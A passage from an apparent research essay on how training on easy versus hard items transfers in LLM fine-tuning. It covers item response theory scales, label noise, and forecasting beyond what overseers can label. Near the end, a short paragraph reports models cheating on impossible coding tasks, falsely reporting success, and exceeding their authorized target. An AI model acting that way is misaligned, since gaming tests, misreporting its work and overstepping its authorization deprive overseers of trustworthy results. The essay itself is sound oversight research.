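System A looks better if the question is whether easy data does as well as hard data, and System B if it is whether easy data helps at all.

Something like this probably happened on ARC, which both studies used. Ten examples of mixed difficulty raised Llama 2 70B's score from 85.9% to 91.8%. A model that has only been pretrained may need such examples to learn that it should answer the question, which Qwen2.5 had already learned from instruction training. Qwen2.5's ARC scores hardly changed after any training, so training on easy examples could not do much worse than training on other examples. The two ARC results are therefore compatible.

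The MMLU-Pro result is harder to explain away. Models trained on easy items scored lower than models trained on harder items when tested on the same hard items. The closest result from Hase and colleagues is the high SGR on MMLU, but its margin of error is too wide to rule out a similar shortfall.

### Training size and training method

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve the difficulty measure. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Math models on 1,000 to 128,000 mathematics problems, drawing each training set from one of seven difficulty ranges. For a given amount of data, an intermediate range worked best, and the best range became harder as the amount of data grew.

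Their reasoning starts from a standard upper limit on the loss (a measure of error) on test problems. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{K}{2n}} + D\right).$$

$n$ is the number of training examples, $K$ is how far training moves the model from its starting point, $D$ is the mismatch between training and test problems, and $C$ is the largest possible loss. Training on easy problems probably keeps $K$ small but leaves $D$ large when the test is hard. The first term dominates when $n$ is small, which favors training on easy problems, but it shrinks as $n$ grows while $D$ remains, which favors training on hard ones.

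Going from the 160 items that Hase and colleagues used to the 1,203 in an MMLU-Pro bin would cut the first term by nearly two thirds if $K$ stayed the same. This would tend to make easy training look worse in the larger study, whatever the difficulty measure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't prove that hard problems need a larger $K$, and their smallest training set already had more than 160 items.

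They also generated word problems with 2 to 20 arithmetic operations and used the number of operations as the measure of difficulty. A model trained on relatively easy problems improved on easy test problems and got worse on hard ones. Losses like those on the ten-bin scale can therefore appear even when difficulty isn't measured with item response theory.

The training method may also affect the verdict. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* used plain supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on tasks such as planning, training on short problems and testing on longer ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the longer problems.

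Results also change when the measure stays the same. Liu and colleagues sorted two sets of mathematics problems by solution length and trained the same model on each third. The middle third worked best for one set (68.3%, against 61.1% for the easy third and 61.7% for the hard third), and the easy third worked best for the other (71.7%, against 70.1% and 69.0%). Qwen and Llama models also gave different results on GSM8K with the same Rasch scale. So if two studies use different measures and get different results, that is weak evidence that the measure caused the difference.

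### Changing only the measure

The best evidence comes from experiments that vary only the difficulty measure. Hase and colleagues compared seven measures this way, and the SGR stayed high even though the measures correlated only weakly with one another. This suggests that the verdict does not depend strongly on the measure when the difficulty groups are coarse. The evidence is mostly from ARC, because the other datasets had labels for fewer of the measures. Hase and colleagues also left out answer length on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, because it would only have separated "no" from "yes".

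The seventh measure comes from models, so it directly tests the complaint about human labels. For the experiments with examples in the prompt, it was the confidence that four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave to the correct answer without further training. The SGR remained high with this measure too. If human labels had caused the hopeful result, the SGR should have been lower here. But the confidence of four models is a much rougher measure than the answers of thousands, so this evidence is only suggestive.

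Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, found results that were more sensitive to the difficulty measure. They fine-tuned models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems in different orders, changing only the measure used to sort them. When they sorted by number of reasoning steps, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.9% on GSM8K with the hardest problems first and 60.4% with the easiest first. When they sorted by symbol complexity, it scored about 65% either way. With 512 test problems, a 10-point gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test problems.

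In a second experiment, the model was trained on one third of the problems at a time. One measure of difficulty was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. For the two harder benchmarks, the low-entropy third worked best. With most of the other measures, the middle third tended to work best, and the middle-to-high range worked best for the harder benchmarks. An experimenter might therefore recommend easy data for hard tests based on the entropy result alone, but not based on the results from most other measures.

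The experiment falls short of testing easy-to-hard generalization because Jia and colleagues tested on whole benchmarks rather than on items that the same measure classed as hard. Some of their measures also don't track difficulty. One is the variability of a model's success, $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 whether the model solves a problem 10% or 90% of the time.

Swapping one model-based measure for another seems to matter less. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the better of two replies, starting with the easiest pairs. Ordering the pairs by a 3-billion-parameter model's difficulties worked only slightly worse than using difficulties from a model of the same size as the one being trained. Two of their measures, how late in training a model learned a pair and its loss on that pair when it hadn't trained on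 it, had a rank correlation of about 0.93. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) also found high correlations among six model-based scores for images. This agreement is only weak evidence about what happens when human labels replace model results.

No published experiment seems to have changed only the difficulty measure on a fine-grained scale, so the claim that human labels caused the overestimate is untested in the setting where it matters most. A partial test could take the existing copies trained on the ten Rasch bins of ARC, or reproductions of them, and sort their test results by grade level instead of by Rasch bin. Sorting the training items by grade would require training new copies, and grades 3 to 8 allow at most six groups.

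Until someone runs that test, the studies from the previous section can at least be arranged by where their difficulty measure came from and how finely it divided the items:

| Source of difficulty | Coarse groups | Fine-grained scale |
|---|---|---|
| People | Hase and colleagues, six measures: easy training nearly matches hard training | Burns and colleagues on chess, Ding and colleagues on chess and contest mathematics: transfer is limited |
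| Models | Hase and colleagues, smaller models' confidence: easy training nearly matches hard training | Ding and colleagues on word problems, Kordi and colleagues: transfer is limited |

Human and model measures of difficulty lead to the same verdict in each column. Transfer was limited when difficulty was measured by chess ratings and contest results, which come from people, not models. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reached a similar verdict with ordinary difficulty labels. It found that models trained only on grade-school problems or only on very hard ones generally did worse than models trained on a varied mix.

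The finer scale could explain the difference between the columns, but the studies in the right column also used more training data and different methods. Coarse grouping is unlikely to be the whole reason. Merging ten accurate bins into thirds still leaves the easiest and hardest thirds seven bins apart on average, out of a maximum of nine. A large effect of difficulty should still be visible after merging, unless the measure puts many items in the wrong group.

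### Why weak measures pull toward "no difference"

Suppose half of a benchmark's items are truly easy and half are truly hard. Training on items of the same kind as the test items adds 10 points, training on the other kind adds 2, and training on a mixture adds the weighted average of the two. With perfect difficulty labels, the SGR is 2/10, or 20%.

Now suppose that only 70% of the items in each labeled group belong there. The "hard" training set is 70% hard, so it adds 7.6 points on truly hard test items and 4.4 on truly easy ones. The "hard" test set has the same mixture, so the average gain is 0.7 × 7.6 + 0.3 × 4.4, or 6.6 points. The same calculation for the "easy" training set gives 5.4 points.

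| Items in the correct group | Gain from "easy" training | Gain from "hard" training | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 10.0 | 20% |
| 90% | 3.4 | 8.6 | 40% |
| 80% | 4.6 | 7.4 | 61% |
| 70% | 5.4 | 6.6 | 81% |
| 60% | 5.8 | 6.2 | 95% |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 100% |

The training works exactly the same way in every row. Only the labels get worse, and transfer seems to go from poor to complete.

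Weak correlations between measures are a warning that this may be happening. If two measures each correlate with the real difficulty at $r$, and their errors are unrelated, they correlate with each other at $r^2$. A correlation of 0.1 between them would then put each one's correlation with the real difficulty at only about 0.32. If the labels and the real difficulty both follow a bell curve, and the experimenter takes the top 30% by label as the hard group, about 65% of that group is harder than the median item. In the example above, that gives an SGR of about 89%.

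This weakens the argument from seven measures. Seven poor measures of one underlying difficulty would all give a high SGR, so their agreement would not be evidence that the true SGR is high. On ARC, human labels correlated with Rasch difficulty at less than about 0.3. In the example, a label that weak would make a true SGR of 20% look like about 90%, within the margin of error of the 96% Hase and colleagues found for grade level.

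The measures could also be good measures of different things. A question can be hard because it needs more schooling or because it takes more steps, and one doesn't always come with the other. In that case, seven high results would be evidence that transfer holds for several kinds of difficulty. Correlations alone can't distinguish the two cases, but repeated measurement can. If two panels of experts rate the same questions and largely agree, their ratings measure something reliably, even if they correlate only weakly with length or grade.

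Hase and colleagues have some evidence that their difficulty labels aren't just noise, since accuracy generally fell from the easy group to the hard group. But many items could still be in the wrong group. The size of the fall in a model's accuracy, converted to logits, would better show how well a measure separates the groups for that model.

A mismatch between human and model difficulty isn't always an error. Suppose the physics teacher's own results accurately show which questions she can mark, and the system finds some of the ones she can't mark easy and others hard. Training on her easy questions may then work nearly as well as training on her hard ones. That is good news for her, and an experimenter who sorted by model difficulty would miss it. The word "overestimated" fits only if the question is about what models find hard. But if grade level is a poor guide to what she can mark,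 the high SGR is misleading even for her.

### Run the test with several measures

*Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (2026) complains that researchers usually define difficulty ad hoc and have no principled basis for comparing their strategies. It classifies measures by whether they need information about the particular task and whether they need results from models. An experimenter can use this to pick measures that are likely to fail in different ways, and then compare them as follows:

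1. **Fix the design.** Keep the model, training method, number of training items, source of labels and random seeds the same for every measure.
2. **Choose the measures in advance.** Include plain pass rate, the item response estimate, results from people like the overseer, and a cheap surface measure such as length. Add a random sort, which shows what "no difference" looks like in this experiment.
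3. **Train on each measure's easy group and hard group.** Test every copy on the same held-out items, so that its results can be sorted by any measure afterwards.
4. **Check the separation.** For each measure, report how far the overseer's error rate and the model's zero-shot accuracy differ between the two groups.
5. **Report every verdict.** Give the gain over zero-shot and the difference between easy and hard training for each measure, with confidence intervals.

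A conclusion is robust only if it holds when the difficulty measure changes, but measures that fail the separation check shouldn't count for or against it. A poor measure can make easy training appear to do as well as hard training even when it does worse, so a finding that easy training does as well has to hold for the measure that separates the groups best. If two measures both separate the groups well and still disagree, the experimenter should report two results, each for its own kind of difficulty.

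The experimenter should separately score the held-out items that are hard by every good measure. If training on easy items also helps on these, the result can't depend on one measure's mistakes. There may be few such items when the measures correlate weakly, so the experimenter should count them before training.

### What an item response scale has to add to pass rate

Pass rate is the baseline to compare against, because it comes from the same table of answers and takes almost no computation. When every model has answered every question, Rasch difficulty and pass rate put the questions in the same order. Kordi and colleagues fitted a separate scale to each dataset, and a leaderboard normally gives a model every question in a dataset. Pass rates over the same models should therefore have produced practically the same ten bins and the same verdict. Their measure stood out for the number of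 models it drew on.

They report that refitting the scale to a random quarter of the models barely changed the order of the items, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. Pass rates from over a thousand models would be about as stable, so this stability isn't an advantage of item response theory either.

More complex item response models can measure difficulty less well than pass rate does. When Kordi and colleagues tried a four-parameter model, it put questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale. It could fit these failures by setting a low ceiling on the probability of a correct answer, without rating the questions as hard. Adding a guessing parameter also gave some easy questions a high difficulty.

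Li and colleagues argue in *RIDE* that simple counts of right answers ignore differences in ability between models. This objection is sound when different models answer different questions. Li and colleagues also hid a fifth of the answers in their table and tested how well item response models predicted them. The Rasch model scored 91.3%, the 2PL 86.6% and the 3PL 91.0%, where the score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. The comparison doesn't include a simple baseline that combines the answering model's overall accuracy with the question's pass rate, so it doesn't show that item response theory is worth the added complexity.

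To test whether the item response scale helps when a table has gaps, an experimenter can start from a complete table of models' answers and delete some in a realistic pattern, for example by removing weak models' answers to many of the hard questions. The scale is worth the extra work if it recovers the original order of question difficulty better than pass rates do.

The other test uses the distance between difficulties, which a ranking doesn't give. The experimenter measures how much transfer is lost on several datasets as the gap between training and test items grows, expressing the gap first in logits and then in percentage points of pass rate. If a gap of two logits reduces transfer by about the same amount on every dataset, while a gap of 30 percentage points reduces it a little on one and a lot on another, the logit scale contains information about transfer that pass rate doesn't.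 If neither gap predicts the loss, or both predict it equally well, pass rate is enough.

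## Items that no one can yet label

Item response theory starts from a table of scored answers, so it can't place research physics questions that nobody can score on its difficulty scale. Some methods extend the scale past the items that are easy to score, but each relies on an assumption that nobody can check at the far end of the scale.

### Unsolved items and unlabeled items

An item is unsolved if no respondent has answered it correctly, and unlabeled if nobody can tell whether an answer is correct. Open problems in mathematics can be unsolved without being unlabeled. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* collects 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures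 (3%), and the other models solved none. The remaining 66 had no correct response, although a computer could have verified one.

Failures on an unsolved item set a lower limit on its difficulty. If five independent models with an ability of 0 all fail an item, its difficulty is probably above 0.2 logits, because all five would fail an item at 0.2 only about 5% of the time. If 100 such models all fail, the limit rises to about 3.5 logits. No number of failures sets an upper limit, and some items may be impossible. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems where a program checks each proposed solution. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the set's creators estimate that 10% to 40% of these problems have no solution of the required kind.

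An unlabeled item doesn't even have a lower limit, because nobody can count the failures.

### Linking scales through shared items

Testers often extend a scale by putting some of the same items, called anchors, in two tests. Suppose a school physics test and a university physics test each have their own zero but share three questions:

| Anchor | Difficulty on the school scale | Difficulty on the university scale | Difference |
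|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

If the Rasch model holds with the same unit in both tests, the two scales differ only by a constant, here about 2.2 logits. A university question with a difficulty of 1.5 therefore has a difficulty of 3.7 on the school scale. An anchor with a very different gap, such as 0.5, probably works differently in the two groups, and the analyst should drop it.

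Shared respondents can also put different sets of items on one scale. Stanford CRFM generated two new sets of 1,000 safety questions and linked them to the original set by having the same 35 models answer all three. The links can be quite sparse. In *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, Robertson (2025) found that three items per respondent and three respondents per item were enough, as long as shared items and respondents connected the whole table.

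A chain of tests could run from school physics up to the hardest questions with known answers. Random errors grow slowly along the chain, so four links with a standard error of 0.1 logits each give a total standard error of 0.2 logits. Systematic errors add up in full. For example, the anchor questions that link the tests are older, so newer models are more likely to have seen them in training. If this makes the anchors look 0.3 logits too easy at each link, the difficulty estimates at the top of a four-link chain will be 1.2 logits too high.

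Linking needs scored answers to both the new questions and the anchors, so the chain stops at the last question that someone can score.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

A difficulty predictor needs no answers to the new question at all. Stanford CRFM built one from the answers of 172 models to 217,268 questions in 22 datasets. A language model, Llama 3 8B, converts each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, $e$, that represents its content. The predictor is a weighted sum of them:

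$$\hat b = w_0 + w_1e_1 + \dots + w_{4096}e_{4096}.$$

The fitting procedure chooses the weights so that the Rasch model, with $\hat b$ as the difficulty, best predicts the models' answers. A simpler version, in Stanford CRFM's slides, first estimates the difficulties in the ordinary way and then fits the weights to them. Both versions use the same weights for every question, so they can estimate a new question's difficulty as soon as someone writes it.

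On questions that the predictor had not seen, its difficulties explained models' answers about as well as ordinary calibration did. Ordinary calibration gave a right answer a higher predicted probability than a wrong one in about 83% of random pairs of hidden answers, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that question text carries a lot of information about difficulty for models. (The paper also reports errors of 0.12 and 0.15 logits, but these belong to a program that writes questions to a requested difficulty. They compare the request with the predictor's own estimate, so they can't show whether that estimate is right.)

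The test doesn't show that the predictor works on questions harder than those it was trained on. The unseen questions were drawn at random from the same pool, and Stanford CRFM had removed every question that all models got right or all got wrong. A better test for oversight would train the predictor on the easiest four fifths of a dataset and compare its estimates for the hardest fifth with their measured difficulties.

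Difficulty predictions are likely to be unreliable for these items. "Find the motion of two bodies under their mutual gravity" is a standard university exercise, but changing "two" to "three" makes it a problem with no general closed formula. A predictor might get this pair right because the three-body problem is famous, but it can't rely on reputation for a question nobody has worked on. Stanford CRFM suggests that Rasch difficulty may largely measure how unlike the pretraining text a question is. If so, a research question in familiar wording would look easier than it is. The formula also gives a number for any text, including a question that has no answer.

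### Scoring respondents against one another

Robertson replaces the answer key with comparisons between respondents. A language model judges whether two answers came from the same respondent or from different ones. For each pair of respondents on each item, the score is the share of same-source answer pairs that the model calls "same" minus the share of different-source answer pairs that it calls "same". If these shares are 80% and 30%, the score is 0.5. A respondent's score on an item is the average of its pair scores with all the other respondents.

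The theory is that the score estimates how much information the answers share. Careful summaries of the same article should share its content, while filler text should share little with any other text.

The scores run from −1 to 1, and Robertson fits them with a straight-line version of the Rasch model:

$$s_{ij} = \theta_i - b_j.$$

An "identity link" relates the score directly to the gap, without an S-shaped curve. To justify this, Robertson checks whether the difference between two respondents is the same on any two items. The typical discrepancy was 0.08 to 0.15 on the raw scores and 0.44 to 0.59 after conversion to log-odds. This comparison favors the straight line because the conversion at least doubles any small difference. The two versions were almost equally accurate at predicting hidden scores, with typical errors of 0.121 and 0.123.

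The respondents included ordinary models as well as versions that distorted their answers, for example by leaving things out or adding filler. These are the results from about a third of the possible scores:

| Task | Typical error on hidden scores | Chance that a faithful respondent outranks a distorted one |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing medical papers | 0.117 | 97% |
| Translation | 0.126 | 94% |
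| Peer review of research papers | 0.135 | 65% |

The errors are fairly small compared with the scores' standard deviation of 0.31. But predicting a score accurately is useful only if the score tracks quality, and in peer review, the task most like judging research, it barely did. Robertson attributes this to respondents that were hard to tell apart.

Item difficulty was also less stable than ability. Between two different judges, the respondents' abilities correlated at 0.87 and the items' difficulties at 0.69.

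A more serious problem for oversight is that models can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose five models learned the same outdated claim about a superconductor and a sixth has it right. The sixth model's answer has the least in common with the others, so it gets the lowest score. If all six had learned the claim, their answers would have much in common and the question would look easy. Models from different developers share errors, so a scale built without an answer key could fail on the questions where an overseer most needs a warning.

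### A trend can end where the labels end

Even a perfect difficulty estimate for an unlabeled question wouldn't show whether the system answers it correctly. The experimenter would have to extrapolate that from results on labeled questions.

Suppose she trains a system on easy questions and measures how much its ability rises at each level of difficulty. She has labels up to a difficulty of 3, and the questions she cares about are at 6. Two curves fit her results:

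| Difficulty | Labeled? | Gain if the trend continues | Gain if transfer collapses near 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 | No | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 6 | No | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The first curve is $0.5 - 0.024b$. The second multiplies it by $1/(1+e^{4(b-5)})$, which is almost exactly 1 for every labeled question. More labeled questions would make the measurements more precise but wouldn't separate the curves. Preferring the first curve requires assuming that transfer doesn't suddenly start to fade faster. Transfer has been fading by 0.024 per logit, and if that rate rose sixfold just past the hardest labeled question, the gain would be gone by a difficulty of 6.

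A collapse could happen because the harder questions need a skill that none of the easy ones do. The system's behavior may also change when it can't do the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Ordinary coding tasks, which can be solved honestly, would give little sign of either behavior. Such behavior isn't inevitable. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

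### The argument that this transfer can't be measured

Bowkis and colleagues argue the general point, using AI safety research as their example. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One alternative to relying on human approval for such a task is to train the system on a related task that people can score.

In their example, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training task is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. The two look similar, and a system good at one may well be good at the other. But confirming that would take reliable judgments of the new experiments, which nobody can give. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, high training scores won't reveal that flaw.

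Most fields can tolerate this problem because later results expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on that, since the first sign of a mistake might be a harmful system already in use. They suggest that researchers could either understand generalization well enough to predict it without a test, or use scalable oversight to get better at evaluating the true task.

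The argument is right about direct measurement, and a better difficulty scale does not weaken it. But the argument does not rule out indirect evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose experiments to collect some.

### Stand-ins and forecasts

Transfer experiments already use questions too hard for one overseer as stand-ins for questions too hard for everyone. Repeating these experiments with progressively stronger overseers would give better evidence. For example, the overseers could be a teacher, a graduate student and a professor, with judging abilities of 0, 2 and 4 logits. For each overseer, the experimenter would train a system only on questions that person can mark, then forecast the system's performance on questions three logits above the person's ability. The experimenter would check the forecast against an answer key that the person never sees.

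If the forecasts hold for all three overseers, that gives some reason to trust a forecast for questions beyond any living expert. A failure would be more informative, because it would seriously weaken the case for relying on easy supervision. A shared scale is useful here because it sets the same distance, three logits, between each overseer and her hard questions, provided that three logits mean much the same at each level.

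In all of these trials, someone already knows the answer, and it may be in the system's training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older, weaker models, because their training data ends earlier and so leaves out more research. They also think a solution for superhuman systems may require a correct argument that no human can follow, and none of these trials includes a substitute for one.

For questions that no one can label today, the experimenter can also record the system's answers and her forecast of how many are right, then score the forecast once the correct answers are known. In mathematics the wait can be short. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 of its 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, less than three months after all of them were open. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts dozens of open problems solved in recent months by AI systems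 or by people with heavy AI help.

The questions that get answers first are probably easier, which inflates the score. Suppose a quarter of the questions get answers within a year, and the system was right on 90% of those and 30% of the rest. It would score 90% on the answered questions, although its accuracy across all of them was 45%. To avoid this, the experimenter can pick a random sample in advance and pay experts to settle every question in it, if the experts can.

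Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case, because Lean can check whether a formal proof is correct. Successful forecasting in mathematics is weak evidence that forecasting would work for research whose conclusions remain a matter of judgment even after it is finished.

### How quickly the top of a scale moves

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose authors know the answers, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. The best model scored about 5%, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Across all attempts, models had solved only three problems, and Epoch AI warned on its website that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades. The record was 13% in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* post. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem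 that no model had solved.

If the problems were all equally hard, going from 5% to 97.6% would be a gain of about 6.6 logits in 14 months. This figure is rough, partly because the problems changed during that time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page describes a June 2026 update that corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. More than a third of the original set had needed correction or removal, even though experts had written and vetted the problems.

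At launch, nearly all Tier 4 problems would have tied as the hardest items on an item response scale. Answers from later models could separate many of them. By the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, models had solved 20 of the 48 test problems at least once. But an experimenter who chose Tier 4 as a hard test set in July 2025 would have needed a new one by September 2026, because the best model had almost no room left to improve on it.
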